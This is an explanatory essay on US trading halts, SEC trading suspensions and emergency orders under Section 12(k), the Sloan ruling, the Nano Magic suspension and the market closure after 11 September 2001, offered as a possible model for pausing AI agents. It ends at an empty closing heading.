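# Emergency and discretionary trading halts, and what they offer as a model for pausing AI agents

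## What is a trading halt, and who can call one?

A trading halt is a temporary stop that an exchange places on trading in one or more securities, such as the shares of a single company. In the United States, some halts start automatically when prices move too far too fast, while others happen only when an official judges them necessary. These discretionary halts, and the emergency powers of the regulators that oversee the exchanges, are a possible model for an authority that could pause AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.

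The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, suspended trading in shares of Happy City Holdings, a Nasdaq-listed company, from 4 a.m. on 12 June 2026 until 11:59 p.m. on 29 June. On 29 June, Nasdaq (2026) announced its own halt, to last until the company had fully answered a request for more information. Shareholders therefore still could not sell when the SEC's order expired, and the new halt had no fixed end date.

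Usage varies, but a trading halt usually comes from an exchange and a trading suspension from a regulator. Halts typically last less than an hour, according to *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions*, a guide from FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers. An SEC suspension of one stock can last ten business days. In a market closure, a whole exchange does not open or shuts during the day. A restriction bans only one kind of trade, usually short sales, in which someone sells a borrowed security and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. Under a ban on short sales, owners can still sell and anyone can still buy.

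What traders can still do depends on the type of halt. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) distinguishes two types in its Rule 7.18, as filed in June 2025. A regulatory halt applies to every trading venue in the country. During one, the NYSE accepts all cancellations, keeps most waiting orders (it cancels hidden ones) and takes new orders for the auction that will restart trading. An operational halt applies only to the NYSE. The exchange cancels every waiting order in the stock and rejects new ones, but traders can use other venues.

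A US halt does not automatically stop trading in the same shares abroad, because each country's authorities decide whether to follow it. Canada's regulator, CIRO, has already decided this for market-wide halts, and its *Guidance on Market-wide Circuit Breakers* covers a general Canadian halt in coordination with the American one. In the US, FINRA may halt over-the-counter trading (trading away from any exchange) in a foreign company's shares when the company's home exchange has halted them.

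Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, are another way to reduce or take on risk while a stock is halted. A futures contract is an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date; an option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell. When the whole US stock market halts, options exchanges halt too, and futures exchanges generally halt contracts on broad stock indices.

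### The people who can stop US trading

Most decisions to halt trading start with an exchange's staff. Rule 7.18 requires them to halt trading in some cases, such as when an automatic price trigger fires or just before a reverse stock split, in which a company merges its shares into fewer, more expensive ones. In other cases the exchange "may" declare a halt, such as when the shared data feed that carries prices from all venues fails, when a national, regional or local disruption makes orderly trading impossible, or when there is "extraordinary market activity". That term refers to a severe and continuing disruption or malfunction of electronic trading systems, rather than to falling prices. Staff must consider how serious the problem is, how long it will probably last and whom a halt would affect. They consult the other venues if they can, and must conclude in good faith that the criteria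 are met.

The exchange's chief executive can halt all trading or close the market in extraordinary circumstances, subject to the board of directors.

Two federal regulators oversee the exchanges, and *Trading Halts and Suspensions for Securities and Derivatives*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes how their powers differ. The SEC can suspend trading in a single stock on its own authority, issue temporary emergency orders, or suspend all stock trading for up to 90 days. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, acts through the exchanges, which it can direct to take the steps it thinks necessary when it has reason to believe an emergency exists. Futures exchanges can also halt trading on their own judgement, generally with no fixed time limit.

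The President has a final veto over an SEC suspension of all trading. Under *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, the suspension takes effect only after the President has told the Commission that he "does not disapprove". He need not endorse the decision, but the suspension cannot take effect if he says nothing. He can also end such a suspension, or an SEC emergency order, once it is in force.

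The SEC can suspend trading in a single stock for no more than ten business days. An exchange can halt a stock indefinitely, Sidley notes, unless the SEC believes the exchange is evading the rules on delisting. A company like Happy City can therefore go from an SEC suspension with an end date to an exchange halt without one.

Private companies hold much of the power to halt trading because exchanges governed themselves long before federal securities law existed. Congress kept that arrangement when it created the SEC in 1934, but put the exchanges under the new agency's oversight. An exchange is therefore a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a regulator's supervision. The practical argument for this arrangement is that companies must tell their exchange about important developments before they tell the public, so exchange staff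 often know first that a halt may be needed. But exchanges also have a conflict of interest, since they earn money from trading and from the companies they list. The SEC's review of exchange rules is one check on that conflict.

The same American share can trade on seventeen exchanges and many off-exchange venues. If only one of them stopped trading, orders would move to the others, and anyone with early knowledge of the news behind the halt could trade on it there. Each stock therefore has a primary listing market, which is the exchange that lists it or, if several do, the one that has listed it longest. When that exchange declares a regulatory halt, all other venues must stop trading the stock, and they may resume only after the exchange has cleared it. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2025), the NYSE justified giving the listing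 exchange this role by citing its responsibility for orderly trading and its direct access to the company.

A halt begins when it is declared, even if some venues receive the message late, and the exchanges can cancel trades made after that moment. A listing market can backdate a halt only in exigent circumstances. The NYSE gives the example of a listing market that lifted a halt by mistake and then declared a new one, retroactive to the time of the error.

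### The automatic alternatives

A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading in a market or a single stock after a large price move. The one for the whole US market trips when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close.

Suppose the index closed yesterday at 6,000. If it falls to 5,580 (7 per cent) at 10 a.m., all stock trading stops for at least 15 minutes. Crossing 5,580 again after trading reopens doesn't trigger another halt, but falling to 5,220 (13 per cent) stops trading for at least another 15 minutes. At 4,800 (20 per cent), trading ends for the day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close, only the 20 per cent threshold applies. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out these rules. After a halt, each stock reopens through an auction, and on the NYSE a market maker may run the auction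 by hand if conditions require it.

Regulators have had to revise the thresholds repeatedly, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts. In 1988, after the crash of October 1987, they approved the first thresholds, which were set in points of the Dow Jones index. By October 1997, when the 350-point threshold first halted trading, it amounted to a fall of only 4.5 per cent. The SEC then approved percentage thresholds, the lowest of which was 10 per cent. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the market fell 9 per cent and rebounded without reaching that threshold. In 2012 the SEC lowered the thresholds to their current levels.

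The US market-wide circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020. Each time, staff from the exchanges, regulators and clearing houses were already on a conference call before the index crossed the threshold, so people were standing by even though the halt was automatic. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun and had to be cancelled. The SEC made the scheme permanent in 2022, although it found that the evidence on whether the halts had calmed prices was inconclusive.

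Single stocks have a separate mechanism, limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving price band. The official site of the LULD Plan gives the example of a large company's share that closed at $25. Its band is 5 per cent either way, so at the opening it can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. During the day the band moves with the average price of the previous five minutes. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". Unless buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, the primary listing market declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. Most smaller companies above $3 a share have a band of 10 per cent.

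Sometimes the best bid is below the price band while the best offer is still inside it, so buyers and sellers cannot meet but no limit state begins. The primary listing market can then choose to pause the stock if trading looks abnormal.

Regulators have left more to judgement overnight. Starting on 6 December 2026, several exchanges plan to trade from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., when there are few traders and the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept, tends to be wide. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the overnight band will generally be 20 per cent, so the $25 share could trade between $20 and $30 if its price had not moved since the close. Hitting the edge of the band will not cause a pause. The primary listing market may call a halt if it thinks one is warranted,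 and trading in the stock then stops for the rest of the night. The SEC reasons that a reopening works better in a later session with more buyers and sellers.

### Reasons for stopping, and the objection

Officials most often justify trading halts as a way to give people time to absorb information. The *Report on Trading Halts and Market Closures* (2002) from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, begins its discussion of discretionary interruptions with the dissemination of information. If a company is about to announce a merger, a short halt lets everyone read the news before anyone trades on it. Circuit breakers are based on the same idea. In a rule filing in the Federal Register (2011), an exchange called them a "speed bump" for very rapid declines and said they were not intended to keep prices from finding a new level.

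Trading may also be halted to protect clearing, the step after a trade in which a central firm works out who owes what to whom. The firm stands between buyer and seller, so that neither loses if the other fails to pay. It protects itself with margin, a deposit that traders post against possible losses and must top up when prices move against them. If prices move too fast for traders to find the cash, or if the clearing systems break down, new trades pile up and may never settle. A halt gives the firm time to collect margin. The legal definition of an emergency for the SEC therefore covers serious disruption of clearing and settlement as well as sudden swings in prices.

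Regulators can also halt trading when they suspect manipulation. In Fox Business' *SEC chairman warns of China-linked ramp-and-dump activity*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins described an NYSE company that told regulators it had no news to explain a jump in its share price. "So we halted that," he said, and the exchange began to investigate. Such a halt is meant to keep new buyers out while someone checks whether insiders have pushed up the price in order to sell.

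An old objection to all three is that a halt traps people who need to trade. An investor who must raise cash, or a fund that owes margin on another position, cannot sell the halted stock and still bears the risk of holding it. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that Atkins made a related point at an SEC roundtable in September 2026, where he said that pauses in trading distort price discovery and that risk accumulates overnight. He was arguing for longer trading hours, not against emergency halts, but the mechanism is the same.

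A halt can keep harming investors after it ends. FINRA warns that after an SEC suspension a seller may have trouble finding a buyer, and that the end of a suspension does not mean the SEC's concerns have gone away. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, says that a temporary suspension can become "a practical death sentence for a stock", though this is a lawyer's warning, not a measurement. This objection to halts is plainly stronger the longer a halt lasts and the less anyone knows about when it will end. Most investors can bear a 15-minute pause that ends with an auction. Happy City's shareholders had been unable to sell since 12 June. Their ability to sell again depended on how well the company answered Nasdaq's questions, and they had no control over its answers.

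## What may the SEC stop in an emergency, and for how long?

The SEC suspended trading in Happy City's shares under Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section, as it now appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, also covers market-wide suspensions and emergency orders, which temporarily change the market's rules without the usual notice and public comment.

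| | One security | All trading | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | SEC's opinion that the public interest and the protection of investors require it | The same | An "emergency", and a finding that the order is necessary |
| Who decides | The SEC's commissioners | The commissioners, if the President says he does not disapprove | The commissioners |
| Time limit | 10 business days | 90 calendar days | 10 business days |
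| Extension | None mentioned | None mentioned | Up to 30 calendar days in total, if the SEC finds that the emergency continues and the order is still necessary |
| Consultation | CFTC, if futures on single stocks are involved | Treasury, Federal Reserve and CFTC, unless impracticable | CFTC, if futures on single stocks are involved |
| Can the President end it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Court review | Federal court of appeals | The same | The same |

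The test for closing the whole market is, oddly, no stricter than the test for suspending one stock. In neither case does the SEC have to find an emergency. The safeguard against a needless market-wide suspension is the number of officials who take part, since the SEC must consult three other authorities if it can and then wait for the President's answer. Nobody outside the SEC has to agree to the suspension of a single stock. (Neither power covers "exempted" securities, a class that includes US government bonds.)

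The SEC acts "summarily", which means it need not warn the company or hear its side first. Securities Lawyer 101 explains that a warning would let insiders sell before the suspension. The SEC also does not have to show that anyone broke the law, as the commissioners said in 2020 when they rejected a challenge from Apotheca Biosciences. Usually, the enforcement division's staff send the commissioners a memorandum recommending a suspension, and the commissioners vote on it. The chairman cannot issue the order alone.

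The SEC must meet a stricter test to issue an emergency order, but the order can cover more. It can "alter, supplement, suspend, or impose" requirements on almost anything that the SEC or an exchange regulates, so the SEC can use it to relax rules as well as tighten them. The SEC relaxed the rules on companies buying back their own shares after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it banned short sales of financial stocks in 2008.

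### What counts as an emergency

The statutory definition of an emergency has two parts. The first, a "major market disturbance", covers price swings and clearing failures. The swings must affect securities prices "generally", so the collapse of one company's shares does not qualify.

The other part covers any major disturbance that substantially disrupts the processing of trades or a significant part of the securities industry, such as mutual funds, even if there is no trouble in prices or clearing. The House Committee on Financial Services explained why it wanted this addition in *Emergency Securities Response Act of 2001* (2001). After the September attacks, the aviation authorities grounded all flights, and fund directors could not travel to board meetings that the law required them to hold in person. The committee reasoned that problems with transport and communications can call for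 emergency relief just as market disruptions can.

Under both parts, the SEC may act on a "substantial threat" of wild prices or failed settlement before either happens. An order issued later could prevent little. But the use of this power is hard to check afterwards, because if the feared event never comes, nobody can be sure whether the order prevented it or the danger was never there.

When a court reviews an emergency order, it examines "all the information before the Commission at the time such order was issued", in the words of the U.S. Code. Suppose the SEC fears on Tuesday that a clearing system is about to fail, and issues an order. By Thursday the system has settled every trade. A broker who lost money because of the order cannot win by showing that the system survived. He has to show that the order was unreasonable or unlawful given the information the commissioners had on Tuesday.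 The same rule should prevent the SEC from defending a baseless order with evidence it found on Wednesday.

An order is also hard to pause while the case is pending. Courts will often stay a government order if the challenger seems likely to win, but under Section 12(k) a panel of judges must first give notice, hold a hearing and find that the SEC's action was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". That process will usually take too long when the order lasts only two weeks.

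### How Congress set the limits

Before 1990 the SEC could suspend trading in one security for up to ten days, or all trading for up to 90 days "with the approval of the President". In October 1990 Congress changed the ten-day limit to ten business days, normally two full weeks. The President no longer had to approve a market-wide suspension, only to say that he did not disapprove. Congress also created the emergency order, which the SEC could not extend beyond ten business days.

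The SEC first used emergency orders in September 2001. It wanted some of the relief to last longer than ten business days, so it kept that relief in force under Section 36 of the same act, a general power to exempt people from securities rules. The House Committee on Financial Services thought this was entirely lawful. It still proposed longer limits in a bill, H.R. 3060, after SEC chairman Harvey Pitt asked for wider emergency authority. The bill would have let an order last 30 business days, or up to 90 calendar days if the SEC found that the emergency continued. The committee considered about three months "a reasonable limit on Commission discretion".

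The SEC could use Section 36 to get around the ten-day limit only because it was relaxing rules. An exemption can only free people from a duty, so the SEC could not have extended a ban this way. In practice, the limit therefore constrained orders that restricted trading much more than orders that made it easier.

When Congress finally amended the law in December 2004, it adopted most of the bill's wording, including the broader definition of an emergency, but set far shorter limits of ten business days, or 30 calendar days in total with an extension. An emergency order that took effect on Monday 1 March 2027 would end on Friday 12 March unless the SEC made the findings needed to extend it, and on 30 March at the latest. Under the House bill, the same order could have run until 29 May. The 2004 amendments also introduced the duty to consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC before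 a market-wide suspension.

### *SEC v. Sloan*: 37 suspensions in a row

For decades the SEC read the ten-day limit on single-stock suspensions as applying to each order. On that reading, it could issue a new order when one expired. It used successive orders to suspend trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin, a Canadian company, from November 1973 to January 1975, apparently because of press releases it considered false. Three months after trading resumed, the SEC learned that the Canadian police were investigating suspected manipulation of the stock, and it suspended trading again until May 1976 through 37 consecutive orders.

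Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 of the shares and had also sold the stock short, challenged the orders and argued his own case up to the Supreme Court. Harvey Pitt, then an SEC lawyer, opposed him there. Pitt later became the SEC's chairman and asked for longer emergency orders in 2001.

In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the SEC. The decision established that the agency cannot use "a single set of circumstances" to suspend trading in a stock beyond the first ten days, even if it reconsiders the matter before each new order.

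The SEC defended renewals by arguing that if it discovered a second fraud a month after the first suspension, it could surely suspend the stock again. It must therefore also be able to do so if it discovered the second fraud on day ten. The SEC added that the statute does not tell it to consider only new frauds when it judges the public interest, so it could renew a suspension even when nothing new had happened. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that a new event could justify a new suspension, but he wrote that this did not mean the SEC could suspend again without one.

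Rehnquist relied first on the plain words of the limit, and then on the rest of the act. Wherever Congress had allowed a longer sanction, it had required notice and a hearing. Under Section 12(j), for example, the SEC can suspend a security's registration for up to twelve months or revoke it, and brokers then may not trade the security. The SEC can do this only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and finding that the company violated the act or its rules. Rehnquist therefore saw the ten days as time for the SEC to prepare other action, such as seeking an injunction or starting a Section 12(j) proceeding.

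A time limit therefore means little if an agency can renew its order on the same facts. The limit is useful because it forces the agency to move from a fast procedure, in which only its own opinion counts, to a slower one in which the other side can answer. An agency that can renew at will never has to make that move, and can keep putting off gathering evidence while shareholders remain unable to sell.

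The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence, and that investors needed protection until they knew about the manipulation. Rehnquist rejected this argument, answering that the agency could publish its reasons at the end of the ten days and let investors judge for themselves.

Case-by-case review would not have solved the problem either. At oral argument, Pitt told the U.S. Supreme Court that judges could treat suspensions differently at different points in time. One justice asked about a court that had upheld the second suspension and then faced eighteen more. If nothing had changed since, it is hard to see on what ground that court could reject the twentieth. Each order also expired long before any court could rule on it. Trading in Canadian Javelin had resumed by the time an appeals court decided Sloan's case, and the justices agreed to hear the dispute only because he could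 face another suspension that would also end too soon for review.

Two concurring justices disagreed about how strict the new rule should be. Justice Harry Blackmun would have let the SEC sparingly repeat a suspension in an emergency, such as a suspected manipulation that it could not adequately explain to the public within ten days. Justice William Brennan worried more about secrecy. He noted that the SEC had kept one stock suspended for 13 years and that its public notices gave only a standard sentence about the public interest. He feared that the ruling would have "no force" unless the agency stated its reasons each time. Brennan had a strong point, because the ruling left the SEC free to act on new circumstances, and outsiders cannot tell whether circumstances are new unless they know what the old ones were.

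### The damage after day ten

The SEC has since become somewhat more open about its reasons. When it suspended trading in Nano Magic, a small Michigan maker of cleaning products, on 30 April 2020, the SEC cited in its order a claim circulating in the market that the company had a patent for a disinfectant that kills the coronavirus, and the company's own statement about its role in fighting COVID-19. Practice is still uneven. The SEC's notice of its October 2026 suspension of TJGC Group Limited gave no reasons, according to *SEC Suspends Trading in TJGC Group Limited* (2026), a short news report that referred readers to a separate filing for the details.

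Trading in a stock on a major exchange normally resumes when the SEC's order expires, unless the exchange keeps it halted, as Nasdaq did with Happy City. Resuming is harder for stocks that trade over the counter, because SEC Rule 15c2-11 requires a broker to review current information about the company, and have a reasonable basis for believing it, before publishing a price. This usually means filing a form with FINRA. Brokers can skip these steps if other brokers have been quoting the stock regularly, which is known as the "piggyback" exception.

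A suspension breaks that chain because all quotations stop, leaving nothing to piggyback on. According to Securities Lawyer 101, after a suspension of more than four business days, a broker generally has to satisfy the full rule before it can quote the stock again. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2020, brokers also cannot use the exception for the first 60 calendar days after a suspension ends. The first broker to resume quoting has to do the paperwork and attach its name to a stock that the SEC has just warned investors about. Until one does, the shares can trade only in the "grey market", where nobody displays prices.

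Nano Magic went through all of this. Dean Metry, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, recounts what happened in a ruling on the company's legal costs, *Initial Decision on Equal Access to Justice Act Application* (Metry, 2025). The suspension was one of more than 20 that the SEC ordered in the early months of the pandemic, and three of the four commissioners then in office voted for it. They had some reason for concern, because in the preceding weeks the average closing price had more than tripled, from under one dollar to over two, and trading volume had risen by 770 per cent.

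Before the suspension, seven firms made a market in the shares, meaning they stood ready to buy and sell them. Afterwards, the company took almost three years to find a firm that would file the form. Its chief executive and a director said the stigma still made it difficult to raise capital and do business.

*Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)*, which is Rule 550 in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets anyone harmed by a suspension send the SEC a sworn petition. The petition goes to the same body that ordered the suspension, and the commissioners choose whether to hold a hearing. Nano Magic had objected at once, filing its petition on 6 May 2020, with more than a week of the suspension left, and asking for a quick decision. It argued that strangers on internet message boards had invented the patent. The enforcement division replied that false information can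 mislead investors whoever spreads it. That is a fair defence of the original order, but not of what followed.

According to Metry, nothing happened for more than a year. In 2022 the company asked a federal appeals court to compel a decision. The court refused, partly because the SEC's lawyers said they expected one "in the coming months". By April 2024 the SEC still hadn't decided, and brokers were quoting the stock again. In the SEC's *Order Requesting Additional Briefs* (2024), the commissioners asked whether there was still anything to decide. That October they retroactively cancelled the entire suspension without giving reasons.

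The commissioners may also have relied on a mistake. In April 2022 they disclosed that the information before them in 2020 included profitable share sales by Ronald Berman, a Nano Magic director, during the suspicious promotion. The company replied that the seller was his brother Robert, who was not a director. The enforcement division said this made no difference because the misinformation alone justified the suspension. That may be right, but the company could not correct the error earlier because it had not seen the staff's memorandum. A review limited to what the agency knew protects a company less when the company cannot find out what the agency knew.

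Metry refused to make the SEC pay the company's legal costs, though he thought many of the company's arguments had merit. The law on costs covers only proceedings in which a statute requires a formal hearing, and no statute requires one for a petition against a suspension. In the *Order Granting Petition for Review and Scheduling Briefs* (2025), the SEC's commissioners agreed to reconsider his refusal.

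Going directly to a federal appeals court may be faster. *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* (Corso, 2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the SEC rejected another small company's petition against a suspension from the pandemic. Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the result but wrote that suspended companies need not petition the SEC before going to court. The text of Section 12(k) seems to support her, since it provides for court review and does not mention a petition. An appeal would at least put the case before someone other than the commissioners who ordered the suspension, but it would probably still outlast the ten days.

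### Suspending a stock to send a signal

The SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin and Nano Magic over false information or manipulation, the usual grounds for such an order. Manipulation of small foreign companies' shares remains a concern, and in September 2025 the SEC set up a task force on cross-border cases, Fox Business reports. In July 2026 two members of Congress asked the SEC to suspend foreign companies for a different reason.

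Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins after the Department of War added 65 entities to its list of Chinese military companies (the Section 1260H list). Their letter names Alibaba, Baidu, Nio and Hesai among the listed companies whose shares trade on US exchanges (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2026). It asks the SEC to put a warning flag on the ticker symbols of such companies, and to suspend trading for ten business days whenever the government adds a company from a "foreign country of concern" to one of its sanctions lists.

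Scott and Moolenaar's underlying complaint is that companies with ties to China's military can raise money from American investors. The House Select Committee on China objects that access to US capital markets lets these companies "enrich themselves in America's economy". Scott and Moolenaar argued that a suspension would give the SEC time to consider more permanent action while "signaling to the market that designation carries consequences".

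The first reason resembles Rehnquist's account of the purpose of the ten days. The second has little to do with protecting investors, and existing shareholders would bear much of the cost. Alibaba's shares would keep trading in Hong Kong while American holders could not sell, and those holders would take any accumulated loss at once when US trading resumed. As Securities Lawyer 101 points out, being on the Section 1260H list does not by itself forbid Americans to own or trade a company's shares, so the SEC would be preventing investors from selling a holding that was still legal.

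It is less clear whether the SEC could lawfully do this. The statute requires only the SEC's opinion about the public interest and the protection of investors, and courts would probably give it some latitude. The SEC would have a good case if a listing caused real confusion in the market, such as when brokers did not know whether they could legally settle trades in the stock. A standing policy of suspending trading in every company that another department put on a list would be easier to challenge, because the SEC would no longer be forming its own opinion about each one. The SEC had not adopted such a policy when Securities Lawyer 101 published its analysis.

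It is also unclear what the SEC would do with the ten days. Section 12(j) would not help, because it applies only to companies that have violated the securities act or its rules, and being on the list is not a violation. The Treasury could impose an investment ban, or Congress could pass a law, but the SEC controls neither decision. If nobody else acted, trading would resume with the company still on the list, and under *Sloan* the SEC could not suspend it again for the same reason.

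## Who decided to close the stock markets after 11 September 2001, and how were they reopened?

The exchanges closed the American stock markets after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the SEC supported their decision. The SEC never had to use its own power to suspend all trading, because no exchange tried to open.

The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m., 44 minutes before trading was due to start. In La Opinión's *Scenes From Wall Street On September 11, 2001*, an interview from ten years later, Richard Grasso, who then ran the NYSE, recalled that he could wait until 10 to decide whether to open. At about 9:20 he reached the mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, who asked him to wait 20 minutes. Shortly before 10 the exchange's head of security told Grasso that the city had gone "Code Black", a signal that the mayor and the police chief were dead. Grasso told him to ring the bell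 to show that the exchange was closed. The report was false, and Giuliani telephoned about 40 minutes later. The error probably made no difference, since the exchange could hardly have opened with the towers burning a few blocks away.

On the day of the attacks, Pitt (2001) announced in *Statement by SEC Chairman Harvey L. Pitt* that the markets had decided not to open "as a safety precaution" and that the SEC strongly supported the decision. He gave no date for reopening, saying only that trading would resume as soon as practicable.

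On the afternoon of Wednesday 12 September, the heads of the exchanges, securities firms, banks and clearing agencies met in Manhattan with officials from the city, the state and the New York Federal Reserve, along with the telephone company Verizon and the power company Con Edison. The group agreed unanimously to keep the markets closed on Thursday and to aim to reopen on Friday, or Monday at the latest. On Thursday it unanimously chose Monday. The exchanges and brokers tested their systems on Saturday, the SEC confirmed on Sunday that the markets would open, and trading resumed on Monday 17 September.

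The markets had missed four trading days. Ulick (2001), in *No U.S. trading Thursday*, called this the longest closure since March 1933, when the markets shut for seven days. That closure coincided with the bank holiday in which President Roosevelt shut the banks. In 1914 the outbreak of war in Europe had closed the NYSE for more than four months.

The private sector chose the reopening date in consultation with the SEC, according to Pitt's (2001) testimony to a Senate committee on 20 September, *The Condition of the U.S. Financial Markets Following the Recent Terrorist Attacks*. Pitt said the SEC had arranged the Manhattan meeting "not to dictate a decision, but to facilitate a market solution", and had "listened first and responded only when the industry reached consensus". The SEC saw its job as making sure that the markets acted together and in the interest of investors.

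The SEC was a little less passive than this suggests. GAO's *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003), a study by the audit office of Congress, reports that Pitt said he had not wanted to send 10,000 to 15,000 workers into lower Manhattan while rescuers were still looking for survivors. Everyone at the meetings knew the SEC could close the markets if it disliked their decision. They agreed with the SEC, so nobody found out what it would have done if the exchanges had insisted on opening on Thursday.

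### What the reopening depended on

The rescue took priority over reopening the markets. The city kept most people out of lower Manhattan until 13 September, and some restrictions lasted until the 18th. At the Thursday news conference, Grasso said that "no desire to resume trading will ever take precedence" over finding the people buried in the wreckage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE, Nasdaq Stay Closed*. Reopening the financial district would have meant moving an estimated 75,000 to 125,000 people through the area.

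The NYSE's building and the main clearing organizations were largely undamaged, but their connections to everyone else were badly damaged. Late on the afternoon of the attacks, 7 World Trade Center, a 46-storey building, collapsed into a major Verizon switching centre. Water from broken mains and fire hoses then flooded the cable vaults in the centre's basement. GAO reports that Verizon had to restore about 4.4 million data circuits, and that more than 13,000 of Con Edison's business customers lost power. Repair crews laid cables along the streets under plastic barriers because burying them would have taken too long.

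The brokers were in worse shape than the exchanges. Seven of the ten largest by capital had substantial operations in the World Trade Center or across the street from it. One turned an entire midtown hotel into offices. By Friday 14 September, the firms able to trade accounted for only about 60 per cent of the market's normal order flow.

Regulators and exchange officials saw two problems with opening at 60 per cent. Trading might not have been orderly with so many buyers and sellers missing. It would also have been unfair to small investors, who often have only one broker, while large institutions usually deal with several. A customer whose only broker was out of action could not have bought or sold as prices moved.

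Some new telephone lines also worked for a while and then failed. Exchange officials thought opening and then having to shut again would hurt confidence more than a longer wait. So on Saturday 15 September the exchanges, brokers, electronic trading networks and clearing organizations tested their connections with one another. Grasso had warned beforehand that serious faults could make them reconsider reopening on Monday. Pitt told the Senate that only minor problems came up, and the SEC's *Market Recovery Information* (2001) reported that all the systems were sound.

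This was a sensible way to set a reopening date. The participants named a day, said what might change it, and then checked whether any of those things had happened. They did not wait for investors to feel calm, which nobody could have measured.

Government bonds and futures started trading again on Thursday, two trading days before shares. The bond market was in serious trouble, although Pitt described the restart as light trading with no major problems. Eight of the nine firms that arranged trades between bond dealers had been severely disrupted. One of them, Cantor Fitzgerald, had lost 658 employees, and many records of trades made on the morning of 11 September were gone. The Bank of New York, one of two banks that settled most government bond trades, could not exchange payment instructions with the bond clearing house until Friday.

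As a result, many trades failed, meaning that the securities or the money did not arrive. According to GAO, failed trades in government securities rose from around $500 million a day to over $450 billion on 12 September, then averaged about $100 billion a day until the 28th. The peak came a day before the early restart, so the restart did not cause it. But dealers were adding new trades to a system that could not yet settle the old ones, and the stock market avoided much of this backlog by waiting. The Federal Reserve provided banks with over $323 billion between 11 and 14 September to keep firms that had not been paid from defaulting in turn.

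### Could the NYSE's rivals have opened sooner?

Some of the NYSE's competitors were electronic communications networks (ECNs), computer systems that match buyers and sellers directly, without a trading floor. Matthew Andresen, who ran an ECN called Island, told a House hearing in December 2001 that his firm had re-established its whole operation in New Jersey within a day. Island was about as large as all the regional exchanges combined, but it was not asked to take part directly in many of the meetings after the attacks. The hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Electronic Communication Networks in the Wake of September 11* (2002), also contains testimony from Instinet, an older ECN on which customers in Europe and Asia were trading non-US shares the day after the attacks.

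But a market needs more than working computers. Instinet had lost contact with about a third of its customers, and its own witness said that the main constraints on US trading were settlement services and links to other markets. The subcommittee's chairman, Cliff Stearns, said that securities regulations barred ECNs from operating while the traditional exchanges were closed. The ECNs also had a reason to stress their resilience, since Island used the hearing to ask for rule changes that would help it compete.

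The NYSE would have lost some business to its rivals if they had reopened first, and might not have got it back. According to Treasury & Risk's *Sandy Shows Wall Street No Less Vulnerable* (2012), 83 per cent of trading in NYSE-listed companies took place on the exchange in September 2001. Fortune's *Why the NYSE flip-flopped on electronic trading* (2012) claims that Grasso "basically bullied" Nasdaq and the electronic venues into staying closed when they could probably have reopened on their own, but gives no evidence for the bullying.

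Markets also already had a custom of stopping together. When a software fault halted the NYSE on 8 June 2001, the regional exchanges suspended trading too, although their own systems were working. The agreement to open together protected both small investors and the NYSE's market share, so we can't tell from the agreement alone which mattered more to Grasso.

### An emergency order that stopped nothing

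On Friday 14 September the SEC (2001) issued its first emergency order under Section 12(k). The order relaxed rules that might have kept buyers away when the markets reopened. It did not close the markets, which had been shut since Tuesday.

The SEC found that an emergency existed because the effects of the closure were uncertain. After four days without trading, many people might want to sell at once and few might want to buy, so prices could fall further than the news justified. A halt can itself cause this problem, because orders build up while it lasts.

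Companies are natural buyers of their own shares, but they can be accused of manipulation if they buy too aggressively. SEC Rule 10b-18 protects them as long as they stay within limits on timing and volume. For the first five trading days, the order let companies make the opening trade of the day and buy during the last half-hour, both of which the rule normally excluded. Apart from large block trades, which the order treated separately, a company could buy as much in a day as its average daily trading volume in the four weeks before the attacks.

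The order also made it easier for company insiders to buy shares. A director who sells shares and buys them back at a lower price within six months normally owes the profit to the company, but the SEC suspended that rule for purchases made while the order was in force. It also let brokers leave out 11 to 14 September when calculating the capital charges for trades that had failed to settle, so that the closure would not count against them.

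The order's first five days began when the markets reopened. On 21 September the SEC (2001) extended it for another five trading days, from the 24th to the 28th, bringing the total to the ten business days that the law then allowed.

The SEC tried to attract buyers without restricting sellers. Pitt told the Senate that it had turned down requests to ban all short sales and to give traders more time to settle stock and corporate bond trades.

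### The outcome on 17 September

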